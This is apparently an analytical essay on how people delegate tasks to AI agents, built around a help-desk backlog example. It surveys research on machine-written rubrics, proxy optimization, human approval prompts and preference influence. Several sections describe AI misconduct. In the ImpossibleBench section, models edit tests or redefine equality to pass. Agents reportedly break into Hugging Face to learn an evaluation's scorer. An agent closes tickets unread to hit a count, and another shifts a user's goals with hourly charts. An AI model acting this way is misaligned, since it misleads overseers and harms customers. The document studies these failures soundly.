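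Huang suggests a test drawn from the DeepMind proposal. If a principal can't formally specify the outcome she expects, her instruction grants a licence rather than defining a task. By that standard, almost everyone who delegates work because they don't yet know the details grants a licence, as the manager did on Monday. The test is too strict for deciding when to delegate, but it describes her position fairly. A licence can still have limits, and these are often easier to state than the goal. The manager may not know what "under control" should mean for 1,000 customers, but she can write that the agent may not issue refunds or close a ticket without a reply, and ask the IT department to remove both powers from its login.

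## When the machine writes the test of success

An IT department can take away the support agent's power to issue refunds, but the agent still needs a test for whether it has finished. "Under control by Friday" is too vague to serve as one, and the manager hasn't written one. The agent or another model can write it instead. Whoever writes the test strongly influences the goal, because the agent will work towards whatever passes.

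### From an instruction to a score

An instruction goes in, and a model turns it into criteria. A model or an ordinary program then scores the finished work against them. The developer uses the score to pick the best of several attempts or to train the agent. Suppose a model turns the manager's sentence into a rubric, a list of written criteria, here with a weight for each:

- The number of open tickets falls by at least 80% (0.5).
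- The agent finishes before Friday evening (0.3).
- Every closed ticket has a reason in its record (0.2).

A busy manager might well approve this list. Now suppose the agent attempts the job twice, on two copies of the help desk:

| | Careful run | Fast run |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 100% of the 300 tickets it closed | 100 of the 800 tickets it closed |
| Tickets closed unread | 0 | 700 |
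| Tickets still open | 700 | 200 |
| Fall in the open count | 30% | 80% |
| Share of all problems solved | 30% | 10% |
| Score | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The fast run gets full marks even though it solved a third as many problems. The number of open tickets is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the manager wants. Recounting the tickets would only confirm the score. But if she phoned 20 customers whose tickets the fast run had closed, she could expect 17 or 18 to say they still had the problem.

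If the developer only picks the best attempt, the damage stops at one bad choice. Training carries it further. A common method, group relative policy optimization, samples several runs of the same task and compares each run's reward with the group's:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Rᵢ is the reward for run i, and Aᵢ, its advantage, sets how strongly training makes the actions in that run more or less likely. If five careful runs score 0.5 each and one fast run scores 1.0, the fast run has an advantage of about +2.24 and each careful run has about −0.45. The basic method gives every action in a run the same advantage, so it reinforces the 700 unread closures as strongly as the 100 real answers.

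### Principles, reward programs and tests

Models have written parts of the test for several years. In 2022 Anthropic used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges responses by principles that people wrote. The model's judgments replaced human judgments of harmlessness, but not of helpfulness. Anthropic trained a second model on the first model's judgments and used the second model's scores as the reward.

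A year later, in *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reward itself as program code. The system gave GPT-4 a task description and the source code of a robot's simulated environment, and GPT-4 proposed several reward functions. The system then trained a robot on each, reported the results to GPT-4, and prompted it for better ones. GPT-4's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. GPT-4 decided how to score a robot's progress, but people had supplied a separate measure of success for every task, such as how far the robot ran, and the system used that measure to choose among the rewards.

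Coding agents do something similar when they test their own programs. In CodeT, a method Microsoft researchers published in 2022, a model writes many candidate programs and many tests, and programs rank higher when many others pass the same tests. CodeT raised one model's success rate on a standard set of problems from 47.0% to 65.8%. This works because a model's mistakes tend to differ between attempts, so correct programs agree with each other more often than faulty ones do.

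Agreement is much less useful when every attempt shares a misreading. Suppose the support agent writes a program to sort tickets by urgency and takes "urgent" to mean "oldest". It then writes a test that checks whether the oldest ticket comes first. The program passes, even though it puts this morning's report of an overheating battery at the bottom of the list. The test is useful for showing that the code does what the agent meant, but it doesn't check whether the code does what the manager meant.

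### What happens to whatever the criteria leave out

A longer rubric would catch more of this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined what happens when some things are still missing, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They describe the state of the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, each of which the principal values. The agent's proxy covers only J of them, with J smaller than L. The main assumptions are these:

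- The principal's utility, U, rises continuously with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it covers.
- Resources are limited, and having more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The agent keeps improving the proxy indefinitely, and nobody revises it.

If the world then settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest level. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy covers, and score higher, so the state isn't final yet.

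How much this harms the principal depends on her utility function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that her utility can fall without limit, whichever attributes the proxy omits, if a low enough level of any one attribute is so bad that no amount of the others can make up for it. In an invented example, the manager's utility is ln(speed) + ln(care), and speed and care can't total more than 10. The agent's proxy covers only speed, so as the agent pushes speed toward 10, care approaches 0 and her utility falls without limit.

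| Speed | Care | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.3 |

Her utility would be highest, at 3.2, with 5 each of speed and care. The agent helps her at first, because it can use spare resources to raise speed without reducing care. She would be pleased with it if she judged it by its first day. Once the spare resources run out, each gain in speed reduces care, and her utility falls while the score keeps rising.

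The theorem's assumptions are strong. A real agent eventually stops, and some of the things a manager values improve together, such as good answers and fewer repeat messages from customers. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the helpful phase lasts. But adding criteria may not be enough, because the result holds as long as the proxy omits one valued attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The agent can keep everything the proxy omits at its original level, which requires somebody to list those things, or the principal can keep revising the proxy as she sees results. Inverse reward design is another remedy, which treats the stated target as evidence of what the principal wants.

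### Agents that write rubrics for their own helpers

Recent systems let the agent write the test as well as do the work. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, trained a small language model that splits a task into parts and hands each part to a copy of itself. Before a copy starts its subtask, the parent writes a rubric that it can't change afterwards, so it can't fit the criteria to what the copy does. The same model later scores the result. A copy that doesn't complete its subtask gets 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted sum of its marks on the criteria.

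The main comparison used a simulated crafting game in which the agent looks up recipes and makes items. Kimi, a much stronger model, was the external judge. All the agents in the table trained on rubric scores.

| Who wrote the criteria | Who applied them | Training in writing criteria | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, for each subtask | The agent | None | 72.26% |
| Kimi, for each subtask | Kimi | None | 73.10% |
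| The agent, one list for all subtasks | The agent | None | 67.77% |
| The agent, for each subtask | The agent | Rank verified successes above failures | 74.84% |
| The agent, for each subtask | The agent | The same, plus a reward for spreading scores out | 65.77% |

The agent had no training in writing criteria, but its own rubrics came within 0.84 points of Kimi's, a gap within the variation between repeated runs. Rubrics written for each subtask beat a single general one by 4.49 points. A manager's instruction probably needs its own rubric too, since criteria that suit every backlog would include little that is specific to hers.

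To train the rubric writing, Lyu and colleagues had the agent attempt the same subtask several times and obtained an outside verdict on each attempt. For every pair in which attempt i did better than attempt j, the agent paid a penalty:

penalty = max(0, δ − sᵢ + sⱼ)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the rubric's scores for the two attempts, and δ is the margin by which the better attempt should lead. With δ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.3 if the rubric gives the success 0.6 and the failure 0.7, and zero if it gives them 0.9 and 0.5.

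This method needs the outside verdict because, if the agent's rubrics earned a reward whenever its work scored well, the same model could learn to write easy criteria and satisfy them. The scores would then rise without the work improving. The last row of the table shows how a reward for something other than accuracy can go wrong, since scores can spread out just as widely when the rubric ranks the attempts in exactly the wrong order.

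In the crafting game, a program supplied the verdicts. In the other benchmark, a shared text world where copies must coordinate, no program could check the subtasks, so an external model judged them. Training the agent's rubric writing there raised success from 51.10% to 60.26%, and adding a reward for splitting tasks well raised it to 65.07%. The final version still called the external model about 35,800 times during training, compared with 147,800 for an earlier method that judged every subtask directly.

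Lyu and colleagues conclude that the trained agent gives itself better rewards than a frontier judge does. That seems a little strong, because the lead over Kimi is 1.74 points and results varied by more than a point between training runs. They also tested only one small model, on two artificial benchmarks. The larger difficulty for a help desk is that the verdicts on success came from outside the agent. A crafting game includes a program that can check whether the agent made the item, but a help desk has no such check for whether a customer's problem has gone away.

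### Criteria that separate one run from another

A model could propose hundreds of criteria for the backlog, so there has to be a way to choose which ones count. Two recent systems, as their prompts show, keep criteria largely based on whether they distinguish one run from another.

In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate simulated phone apps without using any record of whether it had succeeded. The agent attempted each task six times. GPT-5.4 proposed criteria from the instruction, proposed more after reading each attempt, and merged them into one list. An attempt that passed p criteria and failed f earned a reward of (p − f)/(p + f).

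The merging prompt instructs the model to test each criterion on all six runs and drop any that every run passes, which it describes as the most important filter. It also instructs the model to cut basic requirements that nearly every competent run meets, such as "stays within allowed tools" and "no unsupported guessing", unless breaking them is a realistic failure that the proposals had already identified.

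This is mostly harmless for ranking six runs. If all six obey the ban on refunds above $50, a criterion about refunds can't change their order. But the list will omit the ban, so it will mislead anyone who later reads it as a definition of success. The filter also can't help when every run shares a fault. If all six close tickets unread, a criterion against doing so survives, but it lowers all six scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. A criterion that matters to no one, such as whether the agent used customers' first names, can also separate the runs. The prompts are meant to prevent this by calling for criteria about results, but the model has to guess which results matter.

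Some of the system's criteria also determine what an instruction means. Gandhi and colleagues report that, for a request to accept all pending payment requests from the user's coworkers and friends, the system wrote the criterion "Checks funding before approval". The user hadn't asked for this check. She would probably want it, but the system made that decision and then trained the agent on it.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, use criteria to improve an agent's harness instead of its model. Their proposal prompt says that a criterion is useful only if a judge would reach "DIFFERENT answers on failing runs and succeeding runs". A judge who can't see the outcomes marks each run as satisfying or violating each criterion. The system then calculates several measures of usefulness, including discrimination, D, and predictive validity, P:

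D = violation rate among failed runs − violation rate among successful runs

P = probability of failure given a violation − probability of failure whenever the criterion applies

Both measures depend on what counts as success. Suppose the help desk uses this method and counts a run as successful if it brings the number of open tickets to 200 or below. Ten of 20 runs succeed. One proposed criterion is "The agent reads each ticket before closing it." Nine of the successful runs violate it, because they reached the target by closing tickets unread. Two of the failed runs also violate it. D is then 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, and P is 2/11 − 10/20, or about −0.32. A new criterion begins to guide changes only once P is above zero, so the system, working as designed, would give no influence to the one criterion on the list that protects customers.

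If success were measured by problems solved, the same formulas would probably favour the criterion. In the experiments, each benchmark's own evaluator determined success, and Chen and colleagues used a separate set of tasks to decide which changes to keep. Their machine-written criteria describe how to reach a goal that people had already defined.

The proposal prompt also excludes prohibitions, because a run that did nothing would satisfy them. The model has to rewrite each one as something the agent does. "Never close a ticket without an answer" becomes "Answers the customer before closing the ticket", with little loss of meaning. But "Never read a customer's private email" can't be rewritten this way. Excluding prohibitions is reasonable in a tool for diagnosing failures but risky in a full specification, because many of the manager's limits are things the agent must not do.

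### Why agreement is not validity

One way to check a rubric is to have two judges apply it and see whether they agree. Specialists in educational testing, who studied rubrics long before AI researchers did, call this a test of reliability. Validity is separate, and depends on whether the criteria cover what they should, in the right proportions. The number of open tickets is an almost perfectly reliable measure, since any two programs will count the same 200.

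Models can reliably judge work against criteria that people wrote. *Everyday Bench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had at least three people agree on the success criteria for each of 77 everyday tasks before any agent attempted them. Some criteria covered needs the user hadn't mentioned, such as advice about cold weather for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota. GPT-5.4 then scored the work, and two people independently scored a sample. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the people was 0.628, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.642.

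Judges differ more in the criteria they write than in how they apply them. When Gandhi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4's lists of criteria to the smaller model they were training, it reached the same verdict as GPT-5.4 in 89.4% of cases. But when the smaller model wrote its own lists, they included only about 21% of GPT-5.4's criteria. Even GPT-5.4's own lists for two attempts at the same task shared fewer than half their criteria, though this is partly because the attempts differed. So the definition of success can depend on which model writes it, and even on which attempt that model reads.

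High agreement can also hide a growing bias. The smaller model passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, and failed only 1.3% of those GPT-5.4 had passed. During training, the rate of these lenient passes rose from 22.1% to 34.9%, while overall agreement fell only from 90.8% to 89.0%. GPT-5.4's verdicts aren't necessarily correct either. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can be consistent and still systematically wrong, and that their experiments can't distinguish such a judge from an accurate one.

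Dhole and Agichtein (2026) found that machine-written rubrics diverge from human ones and warned against treating agreement between judges as validity, according to *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Divergence alone doesn't prove that the machine is wrong, because people write bad rubrics too. Of 48 rubrics by human experts, 10 gave more weight to criteria that a panel of five expert characters, all played by GPT-5.5, judged less essential. Because a model played the panel, this result also shows where a model and human experts disagree.

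Bad weights can cancel out a good criterion. Suppose the manager reads the rubric for the backlog and adds "The agent solved the problem in every ticket it closed". The model gives this criterion a weight of 0.3 and reduces the others to 0.4 for the count, 0.2 for the deadline and 0.1 for the recorded reasons. The careful run now scores 0.6 and the fast run 0.7, so the fast run wins even though it fails the criterion she cares about most. The benchmark of everyday tasks guards against this by requiring a minimum score on every component as well as a high total.

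A second model may not notice such faults. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 good rubrics in eight known ways, such as by deleting criteria or making them easy to game, and asked a frontier model to identify the damage. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple statistical classifier reached 75.0%, but it could compare each damaged rubric with the original, which a manager would not have.

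### Cost, coverage and consistency

There is still a good case for machine-written criteria. Three people can agree on criteria for 77 tasks, but they could hardly do so for every task an agent carries out. In one training run, Gandhi and colleagues' system wrote 6,245 different criteria, most of them specific to a single task. The judging cost $1,607 in total with GPT-5.4, or $316 when the agent judged itself.

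Machine-written criteria can also cover things that a test of the result would miss. At the start of the experiment, the untrained agent printed or repeated passwords and other secrets in most of its runs. A test that checked only whether the task was done would probably have missed this. The criteria can also change as an agent improves. Chen and colleagues found that agents whose criteria evolved solved 53.7% of new tasks on average, while agents guided by a fixed early list solved 44.4%, about the same as agents that weren't improved at all. A written list at least applies the same standard to every attempt at a task, and the manager can read it.

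The most impressive result was in the simulated phone apps, where training on machine-written criteria raised the agent's success rate from 69.4% to 85.3%, compared with 80.0% for an agent trained on the benchmark's own tests. Some of that gain came from training itself, since even random rewards raised the success rate to 74.0%. But the final scores came from the benchmark's tests, so the machine's criteria must have matched the intended goal fairly well in this setting.

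Researchers could establish this only because they had a separate test. Gandhi and colleagues say that in their method "the judge defines the objective rather than estimating it", and they leave checking the criteria against human raters to later work. The evidence for machine-written criteria is therefore strongest where somebody already knows how to check the result. It is weakest in places like the help desk, where people need such criteria most.

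The manager can supply some of the missing judgment herself. She can read three criteria on Monday in less time than it takes to read one difficult ticket, and she might ask why none of them mentions customers. She may not yet know what else to add, because people often revise their criteria as they grade.

### When the test contradicts the instruction

Once a test exists, an agent may treat it as the real instruction. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines this by taking programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written description. A program can pass such a test only by violating the description, so the pass rate measures how often a model puts the test above the description.

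GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set, which used real software projects and slightly changed an expected result. To pass, some models edited the tests, some wrote special cases for the exact inputs, and some redefined what "equals" meant so that a wrong answer would count as a match. Pass rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and on whether the model could see or change the tests. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the figure is weak evidence about today's models, but this kind of conflict is still common in ordinary work.

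In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

A programmer might reasonably follow a test over a description if she thought the test was newer or more exact. It becomes a problem when an agent makes that choice without telling anyone, most of all when it wrote the test itself. A principal can say in advance whether the test or the description takes priority, and ask the agent to stop and report any conflict. She can also keep one check secret. If the manager doesn't mention that she will phone 20 customers on Friday, the agent can't single out their tickets, and the easiest way to do well on her check is to solve customers' problems.

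## Whether human approval returns the decision to the principal

If the manager phones 20 customers on Friday, the work is already finished, and hundreds of people may have received closure notices that nobody can take back. She has earlier chances to step in, and each gives her a different view of the work.

| Where she steps in | What she sees | What she can still change | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
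| Writing a fuller specification | Her own words and none of the tickets | Everything | Half an hour of writing about cases she hasn't met |
| Approving a restated goal or plan | The agent's account of what it will do | Almost everything | A few minutes, while the agent waits |
| Confirming single actions | One step at a time | That step and later ones | Seconds each, perhaps hundreds of times |
| Accepting the result | A report, a count and any tickets she samples | Only what someone can reverse | A minute to glance, hours to check |

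By the time she knows the tickets well, many of the choices have already been made, so she can change less than she could at the start.

### Writing more

People who delegate long projects to AI write more than they would for a colleague. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to choose a project that would take a few months and describe it twice, once for a new human colleague and once for an AI system. They had 20 minutes for each version, and the order varied. The versions for AI averaged 346 words, and those for people averaged 175.

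Participants mostly gave the human colleague a purpose and some possible directions. In the AI version, all 16 specified the outputs they wanted, half listed the sources to use, and many set rules for when the AI must stop and report. One required a daily briefing that included whether anything the AI had learned had changed its thinking. Participants expected a person to work out what they had left unsaid, but they expected an AI to follow the request literally, or to pick one direction and rush ahead with it. One feared that an AI told to "use a database" would choose something far too complicated to maintain.

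Nobody ran these specifications, so the study shows what people think AI needs rather than what works. The participants were heavy AI users at a single technology company, and the models they had in mind are now out of date. A more lasting difficulty is that some participants said they often don't know what they want at the start. The manager could write 346 careful words on Monday and still leave out the customers with contracts, because she hasn't yet seen their tickets.

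### Answering examples instead

Judging an example is often easier than writing a rule. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean automatically translating an informal request into specifications that a program can check. A request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or dropping both, and a single worked example shows which is meant.

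TiCoder, a system for writing code, finds such examples by looking for disagreement:

1. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. The system runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly, and asks whether the result is what she wants.
4. It discards the programs that contradict her answer, and may ask again.

If G⁺ is the set of programs that pass a test and G⁻ the set that fail it, the test's score is

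s = min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|)

With eight candidates, a test that splits them 4–4 scores 1, and one that splits them 7–1 scores 0.14. For the backlog, an agent could draft eight plans and ask the manager about one ticket that the plans handle differently: "This customer has been silent for 40 days and her router still doesn't work. Should I close it?"

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested TiCoder with 15 programmers from industry and academia. Each had to find the correct program, if there was one, among five suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% when they first judged two tests as right or wrong. They also reported less mental effort and took no longer. When they had to supply the expected result themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, but the improvement over working without TiCoder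 was not statistically significant. On one test, everyone who saw the correct result recognized it, but half of those who had to supply it got it wrong.

If the user answers a question wrongly, the system throws out every correct program. In a separate trial, the share of correct first suggestions rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions, but the trial used a simulated user who never made mistakes. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports that the original version of the system took 1.5 to 1.7 questions on average to reach a test that matched the user's intent.

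Like CodeT, the method is weakest when every candidate misreads the instruction in the same way. If all eight plans close the tickets of silent customers, a question about those customers scores 0 and the manager never sees it.

A specification can also be correct and still require too little. Lahiri describes one for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the answer to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty answer would pass. Likewise, an agent can satisfy "every ticket the agent closes must be solved" by closing none. Automated tests caught the mistake in the list example, but Lahiri accepts that only the user can finally say whether a specification is right. Most of his evidence comes from small programming problems with definite answers, and he lists the move to real systems as unsolved.

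### Approving a plan

Suppose the agent writes, "I will resolve stale tickets first, then work through the rest by age." The manager approves, taking "resolve" to mean that customers get help. But in many help-desk programs, "resolved" is just a status the agent can set. The plan she approved has the same ambiguity as her original instruction.

Petridis and colleagues suggest two remedies that show her more than a sentence. In a rough draft, the agent produces a sample of the result, such as five finished replies. In a test run, it completes a small part of the job, perhaps 20 tickets with the notices held back. She could then spot a bad closure without having to predict it. The researchers haven't tested either remedy, and 20 ordinary tickets might not include a contract customer or an overheating battery.

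Agents do bring people choices before going ahead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 cases in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and also to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval for an action (11%). Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may be stopping at the wrong moments.

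The agent draws up the list of options, so a manager who picks the better of two ways to close old tickets may not notice that she never decided to close them.

### Confirming each action

A principal who is prompted before each action may still approve a harmful one, because the step on the screen can look harmless when the danger lies in what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to keep private.

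They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
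| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People made much better decisions when they could see their original limits and the history. It is uncertain whether the rearrangement in the last row adds anything. After statistical adjustment, it improved decisions by an estimated 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Even with the best prompt, people approved about one unsafe request in four, and they were fresh volunteers making a dozen decisions. At 33 seconds each, confirming 800 closures would take the manager more than seven hours.

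She could try to save time by setting rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional background in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and the third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

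The group with standing rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the model's review. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, a person had approved 133. Even the group asked to approve each action let through roughly 40% of the overreach, judging from the figures.

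Yan counts any approved action outside the original request as a failure of protection. That is reasonable for an assigned task in an experiment, but in real life a person may look at an unrequested action and decide she wants it. The click alone doesn't show whether she meant to expand the agent's task or just wanted to dismiss the prompt.

### What people do with the prompts

Outside experiments, many people turn approval prompts off. According to Anthropic, newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

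That is plausible for programmers, who can usually undo a bad edit. Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions of agents built on Anthropic's models as irreversible, but Anthropic's example of such an action is sending an email to a customer, and each closure notice is such an email. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start.

Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users who keep Claude Code's permission prompts on approve 93% of the requests. This doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the requests may be fine. More worryingly, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of trouble with agents working on people's files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In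 31, the prompt left out information they needed. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. In that case, a tool that inferred its user's preferences from her approvals would be learning from her fatigue or the pressure on her instead. Refusing requests may not settle what the agent does either. One practitioner refused several, then watched the agent try another route and could not tell whether it still respected the limit those refusals were meant to set.

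### When a click counts as consent

In agency law, a principal who accepts an unauthorized act after the fact ratifies it, and the act then counts as if she had authorized it from the start. But under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, ratification doesn't bind a principal who didn't know the material facts and was unaware that she didn't know them. She may still be bound if what she did know would have led a reasonable person to look further and she chose not to.

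Suppose the agent reports "800 tickets resolved" and the manager clicks "Accept". If a human contractor had written that report and the manager reasonably believed that customers had received help, her acceptance wouldn't ratify the closures, because she didn't know that they hadn't, which is the fact that matters most. If she could also see that the contractor had closed all 800 in one afternoon, she would have good reason to suspect that nobody had read them, and accepting anyway would come much closer to ratification.

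A contractor who obtains the principal's acceptance by misrepresentation can't rely on it. He also can't use it as a defence if she kept the closures only to avoid a bigger loss, for example because reopening 800 tickets would cost more than leaving them shut.

Approval beforehand gives the agent authority in the ordinary way, so it isn't ratification. But asking what the principal knew is still a good test of any approval prompt. Somebody who switches on automatic approval for a folder of test files knows that she won't see what the agent does, and accepts that risk. Somebody who reads "Send report.csv to the auditor?" and clicks yes thinks that she has checked. The second person looks more careful, but her click is weaker evidence of consent, because the prompt left out the fact that would have changed her answer.

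By this standard, a prompt asking a manager to approve closing tickets should show how many customers still have the problem, how many the agent has answered, and whether anyone can undo the closures. Without those facts, the manager keeps formal authority, but whoever designed the prompt has much of the real authority.

### Standards that form during the work

Even a fully informed manager may not know in advance what she will accept. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners experienced with language models build automatic checks for a model's work. The model had to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria, with suggestions from GPT-4, and to grade outputs with a thumbs up or down.

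Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered many of those criteria while grading. The researchers call the resulting changes criteria drift. Some people added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two practitioners first required all the entities to be proper nouns, then relaxed this to most of them after seeing what the model produced. One person kept giving bad grades to outputs they no longer thought were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

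Practitioners could also use the same words for different standards. Several wanted no entities with hashtags, but one meant that "#Nike" shouldn't produce an entity at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same code, which looked for the hashtag character and suited only the second.

A study of nine people in short sessions can't show how often criteria drift occurs. The participants might have settled on stable criteria after a few more hours. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants adapted their criteria to the model's outputs, and a new model would produce different ones.

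Later evidence supports part of this. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), Zhang, Wang and Chen had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately (reliability was 0.59, where 1 is perfect). A system tuned to the first round of ratings seemed to choose better ideas in the second, but the gain disappeared after correction for the change in how people scored the repeated idea. However, the average rise in that idea's score was small enough to be chance, and the weight people gave to criteria such as originality and clarity stayed stable, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency rather than new standards.

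If part of the goal forms during the work, nobody could have specified the whole goal beforehand, even with a patient manager and an agent that asked good questions. When the manager later judges the work, she is then stating that part of the goal for the first time, not checking the work against something she already had in mind. This strengthens the case for showing her some finished tickets early, but not for letting the agent fill in the rest alone.

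Criteria drift can reflect learning, as when a reviewer adds a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake. But a reviewer may also lower "all" to "most" because the model keeps missing. That may be a sensible adjustment, or it may mean that the reviewer is letting the model's failures determine the standard.

### When the machine changes what she wants

Assistance games assume that the person has a fixed goal for the machine to discover. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, θₜ stands for the standard a person holds at time t, and the machine's actions can change it. There are then several ways to score the same course of events:

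- by the standard she started with: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀)
- by the standard she holds at each moment: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)
- by the standard she ends with: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ_T)

Here sₜ is the situation, aₜ is the machine's action, R is the value the person puts on them, and T is the final moment. Some invented numbers show how much the choice matters:

| Plan for the week | Value if she cares about solved problems | Value if she cares about the count | What she cares about by Friday |
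|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tickets and report what customers say | 6 | 3 | Solved problems |
| Close tickets and send her an hourly chart of the count | −2 | 9 | The count |

Suppose she starts the week caring about solved problems. An agent scored by the standard she holds on Friday gets 6 for the first plan and 9 for the second, so it scores higher by changing her mind. It can do this without intending to manipulate her. If its training rewards whatever tends to precede user satisfaction, and charts tend to precede it, the agent will learn to send charts.

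Scoring everything by Monday's standard avoids this, but the agent would then also ignore anything she learned on Wednesday. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and find that each either risks rewarding influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. One cautious definition allows only plans that beat doing nothing by every standard she might come to hold. It rules out the charts, but it would also rule out much useful work that she might come to dislike. An agent that plans over a shorter period has less reason to influence her, because influence often takes time to work, but this only partly solves the problem.

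*Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes a similar change that doesn't require AI. People with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers them a simplified version, usually a number, and they come to reason from that version instead. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up pursuing a higher step count instead. Nguyen objects that these people adopt values an institution designed for other purposes, and stop adjusting their values to their own lives. Using a number for a week isn't capture if the manager can still put it aside, but that is harder when an agent reports the open count every hour in a column headed "progress".

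*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude by their potential to disempower the user. The researchers found severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality in about one conversation in 1,300, to distort their value judgments in about one in 2,100, and to lead them to act against their own values in about one in 6,000. In some conversations, Claude passed firm moral judgment on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote personal messages that users apparently sent word for word.

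These rates are low, and they measure potential rather than actual harm. Most of the conversations were also unlike office work, and severe cases were more common on subjects such as relationships. Most important for human approval, users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater disempowering potential. The ratings dropped below average when there were signs that a user had acted on distorted values or sent a message that wasn't really hers, but not when she had adopted a false belief. An "Accept" button would therefore probably miss some of these cases, because what the user approves of has also changed.

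### Advice and substitution

Good advisers also change people's minds. A doctor may persuade a patient to want a different treatment, and a manager who learns something new should be able to change what she wants. A ban on all influence would stop the agent from telling her that her oldest tickets come from a client who is about to cancel.

Whether the agent has advised her or replaced her goal depends on how the change comes about. The agent is advising her when it tells her about the client, because it gives her a fact she can check, leaves her free to decide that the client isn't worth keeping, and gains nothing either way. The hourly chart works by repetition and by what it leaves out, and the agent's score rises if she stops asking about customers. Even though every number on the chart is true, the agent has replaced her goal with one that suits its own measure of success.

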